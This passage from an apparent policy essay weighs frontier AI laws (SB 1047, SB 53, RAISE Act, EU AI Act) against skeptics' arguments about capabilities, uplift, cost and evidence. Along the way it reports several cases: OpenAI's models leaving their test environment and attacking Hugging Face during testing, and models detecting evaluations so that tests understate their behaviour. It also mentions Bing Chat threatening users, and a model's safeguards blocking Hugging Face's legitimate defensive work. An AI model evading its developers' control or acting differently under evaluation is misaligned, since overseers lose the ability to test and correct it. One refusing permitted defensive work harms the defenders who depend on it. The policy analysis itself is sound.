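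Critics have interests too. Aisle has a competing system, and LeCun worked for Meta, which published open models, when he defended them against Anthropic in 2025. These interests do not make either of them wrong. The critics also disagree about whether fear is good for business. The investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry. Warnings could attract corporate customers while alienating voters, but that would make them a risky form of advertising. Amodei blamed the hostility on a "crisis of trust", and said the most accurate criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

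Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone can check them independently. That is sensible, but outsiders need access to a model to check it. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that Anthropic was announcing a powerful model that others could not evaluate. The AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could presumably end it.

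A law can require companies to give outside auditors access to their models. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, but SB 53 does not. Distrust of AI companies, which applies to their claims of safety as well as their warnings, is therefore a better argument for adding audits to frontier AI laws than for having no such laws.

### The case for regulatory capture

The capture argument can hold even if the warnings are true. Its simplest form is that fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If complying with a law costs $2 million a year, that is 20 percent of revenue for a company earning $10 million, 0.4 percent for one earning $500 million, and about 0.003 percent for Anthropic at its August revenue rate. Kahn, who supports regulation, accepted that big companies usually comply more easily and have more lobbying power.

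Amodei replied that the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and pointed to the exemptions for smaller firms in rules that Anthropic has favored. These exemptions address the problem of fixed costs well, since a company earning $10 million would pay nothing. They help less when a company grows past the threshold and has to compete with one a hundred times its size.

The companies' lobbying only partly fits the capture theory. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which is odd if strict rules mainly protect the largest companies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them. OpenAI seems to have wanted lighter requirements for itself. Anthropic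 might have expected to cope with strict rules better than its rivals, as Sacks alleges, but the tests would also have exposed its models to public criticism. Its warnings have not reliably won it favorable treatment either, since the federal government put export controls on Mythos and Fable in June.

The theory fits open-weight models better. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. An exemption for small companies does not solve this problem. A law that required developers to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model would in effect ban open release, because nobody could comply after publishing the weights. SB 53's duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents do not have this effect. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights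 models" while addressing their specific risks, and OpenAI, which has its own open model, says it supports openness within a national framework. Neither position is precise enough to show whether LeCun's fear is justified.

The risk that Anthropic and OpenAI describe is real, even though warning about it benefits them. In July the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Restricting a closed model therefore gives defenders a few months to prepare before attackers can download a similar open model, which nobody can recall once it is released.

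Defenders can only use that time if they have good models themselves. When Hugging Face was under attack, its staff first tried a model from a leading American company, but the model's safeguards blocked their defensive work. They used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Willison called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was making it harder to secure software. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a program that gives chosen defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

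## Whether frontier rules depend on general intelligence

Hacking is only one of the harms that frontier laws address, so evidence that models can break into networks does not settle the argument's second premise, that these harms require general reasoning. That premise can be checked against the definitions of the harms that legislators wrote. The definitions in SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act do not mention AGI, reasoning or understanding.

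### The harms as the laws define them

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) listed four kinds of critical harm, which a model would have had to cause or "materially enable":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
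- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

The bill covered a newly trained model only if the training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A developer exactly at both limits would get 10^26 / 10^8 = 10^18 operations per dollar. Once computing became cheaper than that, coverage would depend only on the cost test.

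Developers had to take "reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is an ordinary standard in American negligence law. The judge Learned Hand famously expressed it as a formula, in which a careful person takes a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction it brings in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and the loss would be $500 million. The developer should add the safeguard if it lowers the probability of the loss by more than 0.2 percentage points. If it lowers the probability by only one in a million, it saves an expected $500, and a careful developer could skip it. Courts do not apply the formula mechanically, but it shows why a developer of a harmless model would have owed little under this duty.

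The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives "expert-level assistance" with one of the same four kinds of weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight", or evades the control of its developer or user.

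The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the RAISE Act's original text, uses the same definition almost word for word. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law of this type.

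The definition enacted in SB 53 and the RAISE Act is narrower than SB 1047's in one respect. It covers damage from a cyberattack only if the model commits the attack itself, while SB 1047 would also have counted an attack that a person carried out after a model explained how. The two laws therefore depend more on models being able to act alone, which was easier to doubt in 2024 than after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

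The EU's definition is broader. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and must affect the EU market significantly, through the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A skeptic can fairly object that "high-impact" only means matching the most advanced models, so the best models of a weak generation would still qualify. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can contest the presumption at 10^25 operations with evidence of what its model can do, which partly answers the objection.

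The risks listed in the European Commission's *Recital 110* include weapons development, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also major accidents, discrimination and disinformation, some of which require no reasoning.

Federal bills vary more. The July version of Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) treated loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. California's SB 53 counts it only if it causes death or bodily injury. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed this restriction to incidents that cause harm among the amendments to SB 53. A developer would probably have had to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face under the July bill, but might not have to under SB 53 unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

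The draft Great American AI Act also dropped the words "single incident" from the definition of catastrophic risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. If a model acting alone stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies in separate incidents, the $2 billion total could count under the draft but not under California's law.

Hashim and colleagues describe two of the bills under discussion in December 2026. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Both would leave much of the judgment about danger to a regulator.

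In this table, AGI means a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

| Law or bill | Harm | What the model would have to do | Does that take AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties from a weapon | Give a person help that public sources do not | No |
| SB 1047 | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Carry out the attack or give precise instructions | No |
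| SB 1047 | Harm on that scale from other criminal conduct with limited oversight | Act through software or machines that people have connected to it | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, from a weapon | Give expert-level help in one field | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The same scale of harm from an unsupervised cyberattack or crime | Finish a long task alone | No |
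| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The same scale of harm from a model that evades control | Get around its restrictions and then do great damage | Probably not, though general ability would help |
| AI Act | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Anything from spreading false content to aiding weapons development | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Loss of control, even without injury | Get around its restrictions | No |
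| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Unacceptable danger, including from AI research with too little oversight | Fail a safety standard, or do AI research with little human help | No, though automated research takes great ability in one field |
| MONITOR Act | Danger from advanced models released without approval | Depends on the regulator's tests | No, since approval would apply to advanced models in general |

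### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

A person who misuses a model supplies the goal and usually much of the judgment, so the model has to supply only what the person lacks. A criminal who understands power stations but cannot write attack code needs a model that programs well, whether or not it could also learn to drive in 20 hours. Doubts about models' reasoning matter here only if what the person lacks requires general reasoning. Working out why an unfamiliar experiment keeps failing might require it, so the doubts are more relevant to biological weapons than to cyberattacks.

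Someone who thinks language models are unintelligent has more reason to worry about accidents than someone who trusts them. Suppose an electricity company lets a model switch transmission lines. If the model makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 99.9 percent of them right, it will still make about one mistake a day, perhaps because it misread a diagram. The damage depends mostly on how much authority the model has and how quickly someone can reverse its errors.

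SB 53 and the RAISE Act barely cover accidents. They require conduct that is a cyberattack or the equivalent of murder, assault, extortion or theft, and operating a switch by mistake does not closely resemble any of these. SB 1047 covered somewhat more because it included crimes of gross negligence, although a court would have had to decide what negligence means for a machine. The AI Act covers accidents more clearly, since Recital 110 mentions reliability and interference with critical infrastructure. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

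Rules on how models are used are probably better suited to many accidents than frontier laws are, because an electricity company, for example, decides what to connect to the model. A skeptic could reasonably complain that frontier laws neglect accidents, the danger that requires the least intelligence, but that complaint supports rules on use.

Loss of control would require the most capable model, and the second premise is strongest for this risk. To escape human control permanently, a model would have to cope with people changing their defenses in response. LeCun's doubts about models' ability to plan in unfamiliar situations apply directly to that case, and permanent escape may well require something close to AGI.

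But the legal definitions cover much smaller events. Under SB 53, a model evades control if it gets around its developer's or user's restrictions, whether or not it aims to dominate anyone. OpenAI's models did something of this kind when they left their test environment. They caused far less damage than SB 53's definition requires, so the incident shows that evasion is possible but not that it leads to catastrophe. One escaped model with access to a badly protected hospital network or chemical plant might still do enough harm to meet the definition.

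The second premise is therefore false for misuse and accidents. For loss of control, it is plausible only in the most extreme cases.

### Uplift

A skeptic can give up the second premise and still have a good objection. A model that only tells an attacker what an expert or a search engine would have said adds no danger, however alarming the answer looks on a screen. What matters is marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds to what already exists. For misuse, this depends on uplift, the added ability to cause harm:

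U = P(success with the model) − P(success with everything else available).

Suppose 1,000 people try to make a weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without a language model and a 3 in 100,000 chance with one. The expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.03. Almost everyone still fails, as a skeptic would predict, yet if each success would kill 100,000 people, the model adds 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 expected deaths. These numbers are invented, and the result could be negligible with a smaller uplift or a less deadly weapon, but a low success rate alone doesn't show that the uplift is unimportant.

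Estimates of how much a model helps an attacker also depend on what it is compared with. A search engine is a fair comparison because almost anyone can use one, but an expert is often a poor one because few attackers have a microbiologist willing to help them for months. A model that knows no more than the expert could still greatly help an attacker who has no expert to ask.

Legislators have partly built this objection into the laws. SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all exclude public information, but they differ on which sources count. SB 1047 ruled out only covered models, so a developer could have pointed to a smaller AI model that gave the same answer. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the information to be accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model", so that defense fails if the smaller model is also a foundation model.

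This departs from a strict marginal risk standard. If an open-weight model already gives people the dangerous information, a second model that repeats it may add very little risk. But without the restriction, each developer could excuse its own model by pointing to a competitor's, and nobody would be responsible for what all of them had made available. The exclusions also apply only to information. An agent that carries out a cyberattack does more than provide information, so its developer can't excuse the attack on the grounds that a textbook describes the method.

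The direct evidence on biological uplift is mixed. In January 2024 the think tank RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment on planning a biological attack. Neither found that participants with a language model and the internet had a statistically significant advantage over those with only the internet. In mid-2025 researchers ran a randomized trial of practical laboratory work with about 150 novices. Those who could use models were no more likely to finish all the tasks than those who had only the internet, although they did slightly better on most individual tasks.

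These results support Ng's point that advice is not the hardest part of making a weapon, but they are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. Only a handful of people in each group completed everything in the laboratory trial, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The models in all three experiments were also much less capable than those of late 2026, and models' scores on written biology tests had meanwhile risen sharply. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI put stricter safeguards on some of their strongest models as a precaution, because they could not confidently rule out serious help to a novice. However, neither these precautions nor the test scores measure how much models help novices, and written tests do not cover practical skills such as keeping cells alive.

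Better measurements will be difficult to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, pointed out that there are no agreed ways to evaluate loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) or help with weapons. Without them, a developer that reports that its model gives no added help with weapons may have used a weak test. The framework would have had the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) develop the methods later, with the companies it was evaluating. The critique also criticized the framework for attaching liability to "severe risk" without defining it.

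The marginal-risk objection is stronger as a defense of a particular model than as an argument against a law. SB 1047 would have let a developer release a model if it had good evidence that the model provided no meaningful uplift, so the skeptic's remaining objection is to the cost of tests and audits.

The July FRONTIER Act weighed benefits against risks differently, in a way that could work against a skeptic. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer's precautions would be adequate if the model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Independent verification organizations would have used that standard in their assessments. If language models are as useless as some critics think, they have few benefits to outweigh even a small risk.

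### If another approach replaces language models

LeCun may be right that world models or some other approach will replace language models, but that would make little difference under most of the legal definitions. SB 1047 covered any "artificial intelligence model" above its thresholds. SB 53's foundation models do not have to produce text. The AI Act's definition mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, only as one way of training a general-purpose model. SB 53 does require developers to publish the languages a model supports, which would make little sense for a system that controls robots.

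The compute thresholds are more likely to fail. If the new approach needed only a hundredth of the computation, a system as capable as today's 10^26-operation models would take 10^24 operations, well below the thresholds in California, New York and the EU. Gradual improvement could have a similar effect. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, then after four years the same system would take

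10^26 / 2^4 ≈ 6 × 10^24

operations, which is also below the EU's threshold.

The AI Act is the best prepared for this. *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The Commission can also designate a model below the thresholds as posing systemic risk. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that such a model may pose systemic risks through its reach or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The Commission's separate guidance on agents adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether the Commission designates it. Officials could therefore cover an efficient successor without a new law, as long as they noticed it in time.

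SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but the bill fixed the $100 million cost test, apart from adjustments for inflation. A successor that cost $20 million to train would not have been covered, whatever compute threshold the agency chose. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. New York's new office will also recommend updates, in annual reports that start in 2028.

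A law could instead apply to developers. SB 53's $500 million revenue test does not do this, because it applies only to developers that also meet the compute threshold. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, would be outside the law if its models took less than 10^26 operations to train. If one took more, the company would have to publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but with revenue below $500 million it would not need a safety framework.

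A legislature could regulate every company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, whatever kind of system it builds. This would still apply to a large company that switched from language models to world models, but it would miss a small team with a very efficient method. A law based on what systems can do would cover both, if there were reliable tests for those capabilities.

Flexible rules also give developers less certainty. Developers want to know before they start training whether a law will apply to them, and SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to take this into account. They can't be as sure if a regulator can designate any model it finds worrying. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Representative Sara Jacobs promising that the SAFE AI Act "is built to adapt as the technology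 changes". That flexibility could reasonably worry someone who distrusts regulators.

The prospect of a better approach does not make today's models harmless, so it is not by itself a reason for governments to wait before making rules. An opponent would still have to show that current models provide too little uplift, and cause too few other dangers, to justify the burden of the rules. That argument does not depend on whether language models lead to AGI. Some of the work done to comply would also carry over to the new approach. A company that has learned to protect its weights from thieves and to report incidents can do the same for a world model, though safety tests written for chatbots may be of little use for robots.

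### Bans on superintelligence

Some proposals depend heavily on whether AGI, or something beyond it, is possible. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers presented a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If nobody can build a superintelligence, the ban prevents nothing, but mandatory testing can still reveal whether models help with weapons or tend to evade control.

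A ban on something impossible would also do very little harm if it covered nothing else. The magazine Reason reported that the Sanders bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development, and argued that it would criminalize today's AI. A skeptic about AGI would have good reason to oppose those parts of the bill, and could still support requirements for incident reports and outside tests.

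The SAFE AI Act falls somewhere in between. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would allow CAISI to limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and to require meaningful human oversight, which in effect would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. That power makes sense only if AI can do much of the work of improving AI. This ability is narrower than AGI, and much of the work is programming, which language models already do well.

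## Whether uncertainty about capabilities favors waiting

The third premise of the full argument against frontier regulation is that rules against harms that cannot occur impose burdens and bring no benefit. This is logically hard to dispute, but nobody can be sure that the harms cannot occur, and lawmakers have to decide while experts disagree. Many opponents of SB 1047 saw that disagreement as a reason to wait, while supporters favored acting because they thought companies would lose little if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

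### The "science fiction" exchange

Bengio and colleagues had argued that if the risks were "really science fiction", companies should not mind being accountable for them, and that if the risks were real, being unprepared would be irresponsible. Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* narrowed the argument to liability. He had just finished two years at OpenAI, which opposed the bill. When readers of his blog dismissed the danger, he answered that they had the least reason to object to a liability rule, since it would cost next to nothing unless serious harm occurred.

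That answer works for liability, but liability alone is weak protection against the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a firm worth $20 billion causes $100 billion of damage, $80 billion goes unpaid, and the firm has less reason to be careful than the danger warrants. SB 1047 therefore also required precautions in advance.

Neil, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, objected to those precautions. He expected developers to file nearly identical safety plans, because the best defense in court would be having done what everyone else did. If the technology was never dangerous, the plans would be "a deadweight cost with no benefit". If it was dangerous and the standard plan had a gap, every company would have the same gap. The second point is weaker than the first, since some companies might otherwise have had no serious plan.

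Legal uncertainty is also a drawback. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, written against an earlier version of the bill, pointed out that the cost of a training run is not always clear, so a developer near the $100 million threshold might not know whether the law applied. The signatories also thought the threshold unfair because one company could spend enough on training to be covered permanently, while a competitor that trained an equivalent model six months later, at lower prices, would not be covered.

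The harm to open-weight models is probably the hardest to estimate. Another commenter, Nick Moran, noted that the original developer would have had to guard against versions modified by other people, including any that took less than $10 million of fine-tuning. He saw no way to do this except by withholding the weights. Aaronson replied that people can easily strip the safety training out of a published model. He wrote that if a developer's own tests showed that a model could help someone start a pandemic, preventing its release would be "the intended effect" of the law.

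That is a good answer for a dangerous model. For a harmless one, the loss depends on whether the developer can show that it is harmless. If reliable tests existed, the developer could publish the weights after a modest delay. But if tests were as immature as they were in 2024, its lawyers might advise against publishing anyway, and researchers and start-ups would lose a useful model for no gain in safety. So both the company and people outside it can lose something under such a law, even when the company is entirely right about the danger.

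### A break-even calculation

How much these costs matter depends on what the rule might prevent. Let p be the probability of a disaster in a given year, s the share of the harm that the rule would prevent, H the size of the harm and C the rule's yearly cost. The rule is worth its cost when

p × s × H > C,

or equivalently when p is greater than C / (s × H).

The table shows, with invented numbers, how likely a disaster causing $100 billion of damage would have to be each year for a rule to pay for itself.

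| Yearly cost of the rule | If it prevents 10% of the harm | If it prevents 1% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.5% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 100% |

Someone who thinks language models are probably overhyped might be 95 percent sure that they cannot cause such a disaster, and think that if she is wrong, the chance is 20 percent a year. Her overall estimate is then 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent a year. If the rule prevents 10 percent of the harm, she should support it at $50 million and oppose it at $1 billion. Someone far more worried, who sees a 50 percent chance that the models can cause the disaster, would estimate 10 percent a year and only break even on the rule at $1 billion.

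Showing that language models are probably overhyped therefore does not settle whether a rule is worthwhile. Dividing the cost estimate by 20 changes the answer as much as multiplying the probability by 20, yet people in these disputes have argued much more about what the models can do than about what compliance would cost.

Rough arithmetic suggests that a high cost would come from delayed releases rather than paperwork. If an employee costs $500,000 a year, $50 million pays for 100 people and $1 billion pays for 2,000, which is 20 or 400 people at each of five companies. Writing safety frameworks and incident reports should not take 400 people per company, but delay could easily cost that much. At its August 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic sells about $5.4 billion a month. If holding back a model for a month cost it a tenth of that, it would lose $540 million. So a rule that can stop a release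 needs much stronger justification than one that requires a report.

An estimate of a state AI law's effects should count costs and benefits over the same area. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published by Andreessen Horowitz, argued that many state AI bills impose costs beyond the state's borders that far outweigh the local benefits. But a pandemic or a cyberattack can also cross those borders, so an estimate that includes a California law's costs to a Texan company should also include the harm the law prevents in Texas.

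Of the four numbers, the share of harm prevented gets the least attention and may be the most doubtful. It measures only what the rule adds to precautions companies would take anyway. It may also be smallest for the worst disasters. Aaronson thought SB 1047 would help most if the dangers grew gradually and do almost nothing against a sudden takeover by a superintelligence. Multiplying the largest imaginable harm by an optimistic share can make nearly any rule look worthwhile.

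The formula also leaves a lot out. It assigns a dollar value to deaths and treats a guaranteed loss of $1 billion as equivalent to a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion, although most people would pay extra to avoid something irreversible. It does not account for the fact that the developer pays for compliance while most of the harm would fall on strangers. The cost should include the value of products and open models that a rule delays or prevents, but nobody can measure that value well. The formula also has no term for what lawmakers learn from a rule or for how hard a bad rule is to repeal, and much of the debate about evidence concerns these two omissions.

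### The demand for evidence first

Five days before Newsom's veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence about the risks it addresses. The 17 researchers, among them Fei-Fei Li, warned that major legislation without a clear understanding of those risks might do more harm than good. They wanted more research on marginal risk, more transparency from developers and early-warning tests before and after release. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a model gaining a particular dangerous ability, to policy responses, so that people who disagreed about how likely a development was could still agree on what to do if it happened.

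Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz took a harder line. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him as wanting lawmakers to depart from existing rules only once they understood AI's marginal risks.

Casper and colleagues replied that demanding evidence before any rule can make the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on the technical choices that led its chatbot Bing Chat to threaten some users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to study, and unprecedented ones leave no record. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

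A shuttle with a 10 percent chance of exploding on each launch would survive nine launches about 39 percent of the time. Similarly, if a $100 billion disaster had a 10 percent chance of happening each year, the four years since ChatGPT's release would pass without one about 66 percent of the time. At 0.5 percent a year, the figure is 98 percent. A clean record is therefore only weak evidence about which probability is closer to the truth, even though in the illustration the expensive rule is worth having at one and not at the other.

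Casper and colleagues distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accepted that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but not process rules, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They listed 15 process measures, including registering models, assessing risks internally and through outsiders, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of these measures and the United States had fully adopted one, a government AI safety institute.

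They answered the objection that this would burden developers by saying that leading companies had already promised to do even the most demanding things on the list. They considered the harm from unnecessarily making a company register a model "practically negligible". That seems right for registration, but it is less convincing for outside risk assessments, which take staff time, may delay a release and expose trade secrets to more people. Companies may also value the freedom to abandon a promise that turns out to be a mistake.

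They also attacked the motives behind some calls for evidence. They compared statements about AI with old statements on tobacco and climate change, and pointed out that five of the 17 people who wrote the September 2024 proposal, including Li, had company ties that the article did not disclose. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they don't make its argument wrong. Tobacco and climate change are also cases in which the danger turned out to be real, and comparisons with false alarms would make waiting look wiser.

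The two groups were closer than this suggests. The September 2024 proposal objected to "highly committal" policy, which most process rules are not, and it called for more transparency. SB 1047 was hard to classify because it combined process rules, which required safety plans and audits, with a substantive ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

After the veto, Li co-led the working group that Newsom had asked for advice. In its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the group took no position on any bill, but it rejected limiting evidence to harms that have already happened. The researchers wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They recommended public disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful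 incidents, all of which Casper and colleagues had listed four months earlier.

Bommasani and colleagues used the early internet to show the harm of acting late. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, although researchers were already warning about security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a program meant only to count the machines online. It spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, many of its weaknesses were too deeply embedded to remove. This history supports early attention to safety, but laws can become entrenched too, so it is also a reason not to write a bad rule early.

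### Waiting, tripwires, reports and expiry dates

The "too early" argument assumes that lawmakers will have time to act once the danger is clear, which is doubtful. SB 53 took effect 15 months after the veto of SB 1047, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Transformer warned that governments might be too late if they waited for a dangerous ability to appear and then needed another 24 months to legislate. The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, the length would grow about 34-fold in 24 months.

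Legislators could instead pass the law now but have its main duties begin only when a test finds a dangerous ability. Transformer described these "if-then commitments" using AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky's formula that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place. For example, if a model could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to make sure that a determined user could not get such advice from it and protect its weights from terrorists. Until a test found such an ability, the developer would only need to write a plan and keep testing.

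People with very different expectations can accept such a rule. Suppose the tests cost $10 million a year and the safeguards $1 billion a year, but only if the ability appears. Someone who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of that expects to pay

$10 million + 0.02 × $1 billion = $30 million,

compared with $1 billion if the safeguards were compulsory from the start. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent expects to pay $510 million, but also expects much more protection.

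This approach depends entirely on the tests, which is its weakness. Bommasani and colleagues cited evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so a test may understate what a model would do in use. A duty that began only at public release would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during testing. Transformer thought it premature for legislators to fix particular capabilities and safeguards in law, and preferred requiring companies to write and keep their own commitments. SB 1047 took that approach, and SB 53 largely does too.

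Reporting rules cost less than stricter rules, but they also do less, because a company that has to report an incident does not necessarily have to fix its cause. Still, lawmakers can use the reports to judge whether stricter rules are needed, and a company that knows outsiders will read its risk assessment has some reason to do it well. That incentive is weak if nobody checks whether the assessment is accurate.

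An expiry date limits the damage from a mistaken rule. If a rule costs $50 million a year and lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, it can waste at most $250 million before someone has to defend it again. This is a reasonable compromise with people who expect the danger to seem exaggerated in a few years. But a divided legislature may let a useful rule lapse, and companies may put off long-term spending on security if they expect the requirement to end.

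Regular revision avoids that problem but requires giving someone the power to revise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general update the law's definitions by regulation, but the final version dropped that power.

A legislature could combine these designs even if its members disagree about whether language models are overhyped. For example, it could require reports immediately, make expensive safeguards conditional on test results, and review the whole law after five years.

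### What SB 53 shows about the predictions of 2024

Some opponents expected SB 1047 to do enormous damage. In June 2024 LeCun asked whether it would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", as Lovely reported. The R Street coalition predicted that expensive compliance would drive companies out of California and discourage new ones, hurting a state budget that relies on taxing capital gains. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported the bill, told Lovely that the stifling of progress "will fail to materialize".

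Nobody can check these predictions directly, because SB 1047 never took effect. SB 53 is a much lighter law. It omits the audits and the shutdown requirement, as well as the developer liability for catastrophic harm that Lawfare lists among SB 1047's provisions. SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.

Predictions of heavy costs continued anyway. R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warned that SB 53's transparency reports could reveal trade secrets and "impose heavy compliance burdens". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* was more favorable, but criticized the requirement that large developers send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments even when nothing has changed. It said this could create "bureaucratic sludge" unless officials used the information.

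The law has been in force for 11 months, and there seems to be no public measurement of its cost. Indirect evidence suggests the burden is bearable. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes striking advances in mathematics and coding during the year after the law passed. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that handles emergencies, so they are hardly neutral, but the advances are not in dispute.

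No frontier developer appears to have left California over the law either, but this is limited evidence that the burden is light. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that SB 1047 would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. Moving to Texas would not have exempted a company, so companies might have stayed even under a very expensive law. Better signs of a heavy burden would be models that companies withheld from Californians, or start-ups that deliberately stayed below the thresholds. Brookings mentions the second as a worry, not as something that has happened.

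OpenAI's behavior is more informative. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have better cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for more duties if it found the existing ones crippling. However, it might want rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, or want to look responsible after an embarrassing failure.

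The evidence that SB 53 does too little is stronger. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and that Wiener called this a mistake. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If so, the company failed to do even the paperwork. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

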